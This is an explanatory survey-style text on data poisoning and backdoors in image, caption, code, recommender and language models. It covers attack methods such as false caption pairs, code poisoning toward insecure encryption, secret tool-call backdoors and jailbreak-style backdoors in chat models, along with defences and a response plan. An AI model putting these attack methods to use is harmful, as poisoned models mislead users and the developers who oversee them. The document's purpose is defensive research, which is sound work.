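An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model gives one wrong label. An attack that promotes an item in a recommender has to rank it above thousands of others to get it onto a recommendation list, and an attack on a text or code model has to produce an answer that fits the user's request.

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) shows how this requirement can defeat a method designed for classifiers when it is applied to text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. Earlier attacks altered varied photographs of dogs so that their features matched those of one fixed picture of a cat, which could be enough to make a classifier output "cat". A text-to-image model trained on these poisons produces the same cat picture whatever the prompt, even if a user asks for a dog playing in a pool. The paper's own attack instead blends a logo naturally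 into many different training images, and the model then adds the logo to pictures for ordinary prompts.

Success is also harder to measure. Fendley and colleagues allow an output's success to be scored anywhere from 0 to 1, for example to rate how insulting a text is. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the outputs are extremely insulting or that all of them are mildly so, and a tester should report which.

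The timing of the test matters too, because language models go through several stages of training and a test after pretraining can miss most of the problem. In one run with 0.1% poison, Hu and colleagues found that the model issued the attacker's command on 0.2% of prompts straight after pretraining and on 22.5% after fine-tuning.

### Who supplies the trigger

In *BadNets*, someone has to put the sticker on the stop sign, whereas programmers themselves write the contexts that activate the code attack. *Poison Frogs* also left the test image alone, so this difference doesn't strictly separate image attacks from text attacks. But that attack targets one particular image, and when Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) flipped the target image left to right before testing in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, the success rate fell from 92% to 7%.

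Discrete data makes optimisation harder, but it helps the attacker here because thousands of programs contain almost the same line for choosing an encryption mode, whereas two photographs of the same car are never identical.

Users of text-to-image models also supply triggers. *Nightshade* (2023) describes an attack on a single concept, so anyone who names that concept in a prompt activates the attack. A filter that searches inputs for strange patches or misplaced words would find nothing in such a prompt, so the defender has to test the model with ordinary requests.

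### What a reviewer can see

A person can compare an image with its label, and clean-label attacks are designed to pass that check, though they don't always do so. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that feature collision had made one picture of a cat unrecognisable, and that another attack had produced a very noisy image of an airplane. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property, usually without asking anyone to label the poisons. They propose measuring how often a human labeller disagrees with a poison's assigned label.

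That measure works only for data with labels a person can check. Reviewers may also look in the wrong place. In the simplest attack in *Nightshade*, the attacker pairs pictures of one thing with text about another. The attacker can put that text in a web page's alternative text, which browsers display only if the picture fails to load, so a visitor would see nothing wrong.

Checking examples one at a time would also miss groups of fake accounts that each look normal.

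### How image attacks fared under changed conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced four image attacks in roughly their original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time. The first, feature collision, is the *Poison Frogs* method. The second, convex polytope, places several poisons so that the target's features lie between theirs. The third, the clean-label backdoor, adds noise and a patch to correctly labelled images. The fourth, the hidden-trigger backdoor, gives its poisons the features of a patched image without putting the patch in the training set.

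| Attack | Original set-up | Ordinary training | Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | Network unknown to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 80% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 10% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 59% | 2% |

"Ordinary training" means using SGD, a common training algorithm, and adding random crops and flips, as developers routinely do. The researchers conclude that SGD makes models harder to poison, but this isn't clear for feature collision. With crops and flips, that attack succeeded 51% of the time with SGD and 42% with the algorithm from the original work. The clean-label backdoor scored the same in the last column because its original test already used a network the attacker hadn't trained on.

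The researchers then tested six attacks under the same conditions, with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and networks trained from scratch. Five attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The best, Witches' Brew, averaged 26%, from 8% on one network to 45% on another. On a harder image dataset, two attacks reached 32% and 44%, so attacks can still work under stricter conditions.

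Attackers can also partly make up for not knowing which pretrained network the victim started from by crafting the poisons on several networks at once. With 250 poisons in 2,500 images, this raised the success rate of feature collision from 17% to 69%.

The success rate of an image attack depends on the victim model and how it is trained. This lesson applies to other systems too, since the success of attacks on code models and recommenders also depended heavily on the victim's model.

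The size of the drop may not carry over. Random crops and flips can disrupt a pixel pattern that an attacker has tuned to one network. An unsafe line of code or a fluent false claim isn't tuned to any network, so there is less to disrupt. Rephrasing, probably the closest equivalent for text, worked against planted nonsense strings but left most false claims in place.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested whether the share of poisoned data predicts success. They kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000:

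| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 500 poisons in 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 53% |

Three attacks became stronger and one became much weaker, so 1% doesn't describe a fixed level of danger even among image classifiers.

### Very few poisons among millions of captioned images

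CLIP learns from pictures and their captions. It has an image network and a text network, and training brings the embeddings of a picture and its own caption closer together than those of mismatched pairs. The user classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked this kind of model by adding false pairs:

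1. Choose a target picture and a wrong label, such as "basketball".
2. Collect captions from the training data that contain that word.
3. Add copies of the picture, each with a different one of these captions.

The captions have to vary because the attacker can't set a label directly. With only one false pair, training could move the picture's embedding towards the caption's or the reverse, and only the first helps the attacker. When the same picture is paired with many captions, moving its embedding is easier than moving all of theirs. For a backdoor, the attacker uses different pictures that all contain the same small patch.

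Three false pairs among 3 million made the model misclassify the target picture 40% of the time. Fifteen false pairs among 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. A backdoor with 300 patched pictures among 3 million worked about half the time. In the expired-domain attack, on a dataset more than 100 times as large, Carlini and colleagues could not control the captions, so they replaced pictures whose captions already contained the label they wanted. The replacements made up 0.00025% of the data.

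Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, contrast the 0.01% of the training data that must be poisoned to backdoor CLIP with the 1% to 10% that attacks on labelled images generally need. The numbers of poisons are much closer, at 300 for the CLIP backdoor and 500 for the common test for image classifiers. Caption-trained models therefore look at least a hundred times as vulnerable only when poisoning is measured as a share of the training data.

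Carlini and Terzis also kept the 300 poisons and shrank the dataset to as few as 50,000 pairs, at which point the poisons made up 0.6% of it. The backdoor's strength hardly changed. The percentage is therefore so low because the full dataset is large, but a larger dataset didn't reduce the number of poisons needed. Dilution does eventually weaken the attack. With only 75 poisons, the effect held in datasets of up to about a million pairs but weakened at two and three million.

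Text models show a similar pattern. In Souly and colleagues' language-switching test, attacks with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% were about equally strong once the model had seen the same number of poisoned samples.

### What human checking explains

The three false pairs contained the target picture itself. An attacker on a human-labelled dataset can't do this, since a labeller would see a fish marked as a dog. Much of the optimisation in clean-label image attacks is meant to get past that labeller. An attacker doesn't need it if nobody compares pictures with captions, because even an obvious mismatch will go unnoticed.

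| Training data | Poisons | Share | Could the attacker use a wrong label or caption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images (CIFAR-10) | 500 | 1% | No | 26% at best |
| Labelled sentences (sentiment) | 50 | 0.07% | Yes | 100% |
| Captioned images | 300 | 0.01% | Yes | About 50% |
| Web text | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens | There are no labels | Gibberish after the trigger |

The sentiment classifier is a useful comparison because it learned from a small labelled dataset, yet 50 wrongly labelled sentences were enough to poison it. This suggests that the freedom to use wrong labels matters at least as much as the difference between images and text. However, the attacks had different goals, and no experiment has varied the type of data, the size of the dataset and the human checks separately, so nobody can say how much of the gap each one explains.

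### Evidence from newer image models

Work since 2025 mostly supports the idea that how a model learns matters as much as the type of data. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) tested models that describe pictures in words. Attacks that replaced an object's name in the training captions, such as "cat" with "computer", almost always succeeded, with little loss of ordinary performance. This method needs no change to the pictures and closely resembles replacing a safe setting with an unsafe one in a code file.

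*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, explains that poisoning a multimodal contrastive model changes how its embeddings are arranged, as well as the boundaries between classes. The word-embedding attack works in a similar way.

Detection results are mixed. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that detectors designed for labelled data can fail on CLIP, but that poisoned pictures have unusually few close neighbours among the embeddings. One of their scores compares a picture $q$ with the $k$ pictures nearest to it:

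$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \,\in\, N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

$N_k(q)$ is the set of those neighbours, and $d_k$ is a picture's distance to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for $q$ and 0.2 for each neighbour, the score is 3. A picture in an evenly filled region scores about 1. Unlike a spectral signature, this score can detect poison that is too rare to affect the overall pattern of the data.

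The method can screen about 3 million pairs within 15 minutes on four graphics processors. It also found an apparently unintentional backdoor in the original dataset and in a popular public model trained on it. A team could try the same score on code, but varied coding habits might cause many false alarms.

Triggers that are ordinary words are harder to detect. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) used a common word as the trigger and a related payload. Distances measured with a pretrained CLIP model largely overlapped for clean and poisoned examples, so no threshold could separate the two well. Detectors fail similarly on code with ordinary triggers, although the model in this study handles images.

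Learning from unlabelled or captioned data doesn't always make poisoning easy. *TooBad* (2026) tested backdoors in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Earlier attacks failed completely when 0.1% to 1% of the data was poisoned, but an attack with an optimised trigger succeeded 68.4% of the time at 0.2% poisoning and 93% at 1%.

Clean examples of the targeted concept can also make poisoning harder. *Nightshade* predicted more difficulty with models that had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean samples. As with encryption modes, the amount of clean data about the targeted concept may matter more than the size of the whole dataset.

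The number of poisons needed also depends on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that tried to make an agent call a tool secretly. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples planted the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poison, and success became common only at about 1,000. The poisoned share showed no steady relationship with success. This supports counting poisons rather than measuring their share, although the clean data varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The figure of 250 documents would have been too low for this attack.

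Pixel optimisation is still in use. *DPOison-VL* (2026) attacks recent models that answer questions about pictures, during training on pairs of answers with the better one marked. It uses gradients to alter the pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes a less direct attack, which poisons the model that writes captions for a text-to-image model's training data. A developer who uses machine-written captions therefore has to check the captioning model as well as the pictures.

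### What carries over

| Lesson from image classifiers | Does it carry over? | What to do for recommenders, code and text |
|---|---|---|
| Good accuracy on clean data doesn't rule out a backdoor | Yes | Also measure the affected item, code library or subject separately |
| Results depend on the victim's model and training | Yes | Test on a model the attacker didn't use, with the usual filters switched on |
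| Repeatedly pairing a trigger with a payload can plant a backdoor | Yes | Expect exact actions to need more examples than gibberish |
| A percentage alone doesn't describe the attacker's budget | Yes | Report the number of poisons, their share and the competing clean examples |
| Gradients can shape the poison | With changes | Allow for rounding, word swaps, searches in jumps and handwritten poison |
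| Success is the share of wrong labels | With changes | Use hit rates for lists and scores for generated output, and test after each training stage |
| A clean-label poison can pass human review | With changes | Ask whether a reviewer would accept the file, sentence or account |
| Random changes to training images weaken poison | With changes | Try rephrasing text, but expect many false claims to survive |
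| Unusual internal features reveal poison | Sometimes | Try local outlier scores, and measure false positives before deleting anything |
| A limit on pixel changes keeps poison hard to notice | No | Check meaning and plausibility, since one word can reverse a sentence |
| Removing strange patches from inputs stops the attack | Not if users produce the trigger | Test ordinary prompts and coding contexts |
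| Reviewers can check training examples one at a time | Not for coordinated accounts | Look for groups that chose the same items |

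## Limiting, tracing and removing poison

Some poison will get past any screening. A developer can limit the damage in advance by capping how much any one source contributes, or by training several models on separate data and combining their outputs by vote. If the model still produces bad outputs, the developer has to trace the cause and repair the model.

### Capping one source's influence

In the earlier encryption example, 800 poisoned files raised the share of ECB from 4 in 100 examples to 804 in 900, or 89%. Suppose all 800 came from one repository, the honest examples came from many, and the developer had kept at most five examples of this choice from each repository. ECB would then have made up 9 of 105 examples, or 9%. The attacker would need 160 repositories to get all 800 files in.

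A cap like this works only for choices the developer has thought of. It also does little against an attack that needs just 20 files, since the attacker could spread them across four repositories. A cap on the total size of a repository would remove more training code, because large repositories supply much of it.

The obvious limit for a recommender is on the number of ratings per account. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, note that a single fake account in MovieLens-100k could rate all 1,682 films, which would equal 1.7% of the genuine ratings. The average user in that dataset rated 106. But the fake accounts in the item-similarity example chose only two items each, so no reasonable limit on ratings would have stopped them. Giving new accounts a quarter of the normal weight would have raised the number of fake accounts needed from 16 to 63, but it would also have reduced the influence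 of real new customers.

### Letting separate models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the idea of limited influence into a guarantee for classifiers:

1. Assign each training example to one of $k$ parts, using a rule that depends only on the example itself. Adding a poison then can't move any other example.
2. Train one model on each part, with fixed random choices so that the same data always gives the same model.
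3. Let every model vote on each new input, and return the most popular answer.

An added or deleted example changes one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 31 to 19. After five votes switch sides, the original winner still leads 26 to 24, but a sixth switch makes it a tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered label, so the guarantee covers six changes if that label was the original winner and five if it wasn't.

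Editing an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part and may add the new version to another. A guarantee against five changes therefore covers five added poisoned examples but only two edited ones.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, and the developer doesn't need a clean dataset to use it. If the data behind the 31 to 19 result already contained five added poisoned examples, removing them would not change the answer.

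The difficulty is that each model learns from much less data. The table's last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test images are still correctly labelled and covered by the guarantee.

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
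| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On MNIST the vote works well because a model can learn to read digits from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 made the models so inaccurate that their votes were more divided and the guarantee got weaker. The guarantee also covers only nine changes, far fewer than the 500 poisons in the common test of image attacks. The vote might still be correct after a larger attack, but this isn't guaranteed. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this method is close to the best possible if the paper's conjecture is true and each model learns as much as it can from little data.

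The proof requires only that each change affect one part, so a developer could assign whole repositories, websites or accounts to parts instead of assigning files individually. A repository with 800 poisoned files would then control only one vote. The guarantee would apply to a number of poisoned sources instead of poisoned files, so an attacker would have to spread the poison over many sources.

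### Why voting is expensive for language models

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that voting methods can require a developer to train, store and run thousands of models, and may need thousands of times more data than a single classifier.

Guarantees against poisoning are harder to give for generated text than for a classifier's single answer, because a language model writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. A guarantee for the tenth token doesn't hold if poison can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, handle this by having all the models in an ensemble vote on each token before any of them continues. They also offer an easier guarantee, that a particular harmful output won't appear even if the wording changes in other ways.

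They tested this on an agent that chooses which software tool to call. They split 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on each part. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid call. This guarantee is close to the maximum possible with 500 models voting. It doesn't ensure the call is correct, and the winning tool was right only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

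An answer took 150 seconds when one graphics processor ran the 500 models in turn, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. The models can instead generate a whole phrase and vote once, but long phrases split the vote because few models produce exactly the same words.

A vote among models can make an attack less successful even when it can't guarantee protection. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of a human preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen name or topic. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model, but at most 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models. With that much poison, all 20 models must have trained on some of it. The vote may have helped because each model trained on only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, although these made up about the same share of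 its data.

All the voters in these experiments started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in the pretraining data could have reached every one of them. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would require pretraining hundreds of models separately, each on a small fraction of the text, which is hardly practical for a leading model.

### Guarantees for recommenders

Small recommenders take much less computation to train, so voting is more realistic for them. PORE draws a random sample of users, trains a recommender on their ratings, and uses it to recommend one item to each user in the sample. It repeats this up to 100,000 times and gives each user the ten items with the most votes. Jia and colleagues can prove that, for a given number of fake accounts, at least $r$ of a user's ten recommendations will stay the same, however those accounts rate items.

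The guarantee depends on enough samples containing no fake accounts. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, and samples usually contained 500. With ten fake accounts, about 42% of samples would contain none. With 60 fake accounts, about 1% of the number of users and a proportion used in many attack experiments, only 0.6% of samples would contain none. Reducing the sample size to 100 users would raise this to 37%, but Jia and colleagues expect very small samples to make the recommendations less accurate.

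Without an attack, voting reduced accuracy little or not at all. On MovieLens-1M, with samples of 1,000 users, the share of recommended items that users had rated in the test data fell from 27.0% to 26.3% for an item-similarity recommender and rose from 32.4% to 36.3% for BPR.

PORE protects against attacks that aim to make recommendations worse overall. Jia and colleagues leave item promotion, which is what most sellers would want, to future work. Even with a proof that nine of ten recommendations will stay the same, the attacker's product could take the tenth place.

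*Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) gives a similar guarantee for recommenders that treat users and items as a network. It makes many copies of the network, randomly deletes users and ratings from each, and combines the resulting recommendations. Many guarantees for image models instead rely on adding small random noise to the input, but the survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) explains that this is difficult for recommenders because their inputs are discrete.

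### Tracing a bad completion with CodeTracer

Once a user reports a bad answer, the developer knows something that no screen did, which is what the payload looks like. CodeTracer, from Gao and colleagues, uses the report to search the training data:

1. A language model reads the reported prompt and completion and writes a "fingerprint". This describes the unsafe behaviour, gives its plainest form, lists ways of disguising it and quotes the unsafe code.
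2. A second model turns the quoted code into an embedding. It does the same for every function in every training file, and scores each file by its most similar function. The 500 files with the highest scores go on a shortlist.
3. The language model compares each file on the shortlist with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

CodeTracer scores a file by its best function because a payload may be only a few lines in a long file. Without the fingerprint, CodeTracer missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files.

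In every case across the eight attacks and three unsafe calls, CodeTracer missed an average of at most 3% of the poisoned files. It still missed only 2% to 5% when the attacker knew the method and tried to evade it. A trace took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

In the attacks with 20 poisoned files, only 22% to 44% of the files CodeTracer flagged were poisoned, even though its false positive rates look perfect. In the simplest attack on one call, for example, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. That is 0.05%, which the paper rounds to 0.00, but it means that only a third of the roughly 60 flagged files were poisoned.

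Deleting 40 extra files from 80,000 would barely affect training. Wrongly blaming their authors would be more serious, so someone should check the flagged files before the developer bans an account or reports a repository.

The shortlist also limits how many poisoned files one trace can find. If the list holds 500 files, the developer would need a longer list or several traces to find all 800 in an attack like the one in 2021. The method works only if the developer has kept the training data.

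CodeTracer assumes that users report failures honestly and that a backdoor caused them. Someone could file a false report to get a competitor's code removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest a brief human review. The developer should also try to reproduce the failure. Even a real failure may have another cause, since clean models sometimes suggest unsafe code. The trace would then probably lead to unpoisoned files that happen to use the same call as the suggested code.

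### Retraining without the poison

Deleting the poisoned files and training again is the most direct repair. When Gao and colleagues did this after a trace, the attacks almost stopped working. Fine-tuning again is usually affordable, but repeating the pretraining of a large model may not be. The developer can avoid repeating all of the training by restarting from a copy saved before the poison entered. If the system combines the votes of models trained on separate parts of the data, only the models whose parts contained the poison need retraining.

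Further training on clean data requires fewer resources, and Fendley and colleagues report that it weakens some attacks on language models but doesn't always work. They also cite evidence that putting a few correct examples in the prompt can reduce the effect of some poisoned instruction data. This could help while a developer prepares a lasting repair, but the backdoor would remain in the weights.

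### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning removes the parts of a network that clean inputs hardly use, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It then trains the model on trusted data to recover lost accuracy. Schuster and colleagues tried this on their poisoned code models. They removed the 80% of GPT-2's last-layer units that had the smallest activations, then fine-tuned the model on held-out clean code.

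The table shows how often the model suggested the unsafe option before the attack, after data poisoning and after the repair. The last row is for the target's own files.

| Model and attack | First suggestion | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB, all files | 0% → 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% → 93.6% |
| GPT-2, old SSL version, all files | 2.2% → 90.5% → 0.1% | 91.2% → 100% → 61.5% |
| Pythia, old SSL version, all files | 0% → 39.5% → 7.3% | 4.2% → 93.4% → 69.9% |
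| Pythia, old SSL version, targeted | 0% → 96.7% → 33.3% | 3.3% → 100% → 70.6% |

The top-five results would be misleading without the figures from before the attack. ECB still appeared in 93.6% of GPT-2's lists after the repair, but it had appeared in all of them before the attack. The repair did fail for Pythia, which still listed the old SSL version 69.9% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the clean model.

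The repair also made both models less accurate on ordinary code. Schuster and colleagues report losses of up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, though the rates they publish imply slightly more, 2.5 and 7.1. Data poisoning itself had hardly affected accuracy, so the repair reduced it more than the attack did.

### Repairing a model from one report

A developer who has the weights but not the training data can't use CodeTracer. *Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for chat models with a backdoor that makes them obey harmful requests. The developer starts with one reported prompt, the model's unsafe answer to it, and a small trusted set of harmless and harmful prompts.

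Training the model to refuse the reported prompt would fix only the symptom, because the trigger would still work in other requests. Patcher therefore looks for the trigger first. It gives each token $i$ in the prompt a score

$$S_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{e_i} \big(-\log p(r \mid x)\big) \right\rVert_2$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the unsafe answer and $e_i$ is the token's embedding. The score measures how much a small change to the token would alter the probability of that answer. K-means then sorts the scores into a high group and a low group, and Patcher treats the tokens in the high group as the trigger.

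Next, Patcher inserts those tokens into other harmful prompts, in the same order but at varying positions, and trains the model to refuse them. It also trains on harmful prompts without the trigger. To keep the model useful, it penalises changes in the model's answers to harmless prompts. Gao, Quan and colleagues report that the method neutralised backdoors from several kinds of attack while preserving the model's ordinary abilities.

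K-means will find a high group even if the prompt contains no trigger. In this setting the mistake should do little damage, since the model only learns to refuse harmful requests more often. The method would be harder to adapt to code completion, where the trigger may be the task of choosing an encryption mode and the model has to give a good answer instead of refusing.

### A response plan

The following order keeps the evidence intact and protects users before the slower work begins:

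1. Save the report, the exact version of the model, its settings, the training data and the record of sources.
2. Reproduce the failure. Run the prompt many times on the current model and on an earlier version. If both fail equally often, recent poison is unlikely. If the system searches documents, repeat the test with search turned off.
3. Protect users. Return to the earlier version if it is safe, or block the known payload in the output. A shop can temporarily stop recommending the suspicious item while it checks for genuine buyers.
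4. Trace the cause, and have a person review what the trace flags. Look at everything else from the same account, repository or website.
5. Remove the confirmed poison and retrain from a copy saved before it entered. If that costs too much, repair the weights.
6. Test the repaired model before releasing it.
7. Close the route the attacker used, for example with a cap on each source or a new screening rule.

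### Testing the repair

A repair has worked if the model produces the payload no more often than a clean model does and is still as good at everything else. The developer can test this by running the repaired model alongside the clean and poisoned ones, using the earlier test protocol for code models. If no clean version exists, the developer can roughly estimate the normal rate of payloads from a smaller model trained without the suspect sources.

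The prompts should include variations of the trigger, because a model can learn to handle the reported prompt and still fail on similar ones. For a targeted attack, they should also include files from the target. The developer should also check the suggestions below the first, since Pythia's repaired model still listed the old SSL version in most tests.

A test that finds no payloads is informative only if it uses enough prompts. If none of 40 independent prompts produces the payload, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. With 300 prompts, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

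If the model is trained further after the test, the developer should repeat the whole test. The developer can also rehearse the response to poisoning by planting harmless backdoors, then measuring how many poisoned files the trace finds and how many clean files it would have deleted.
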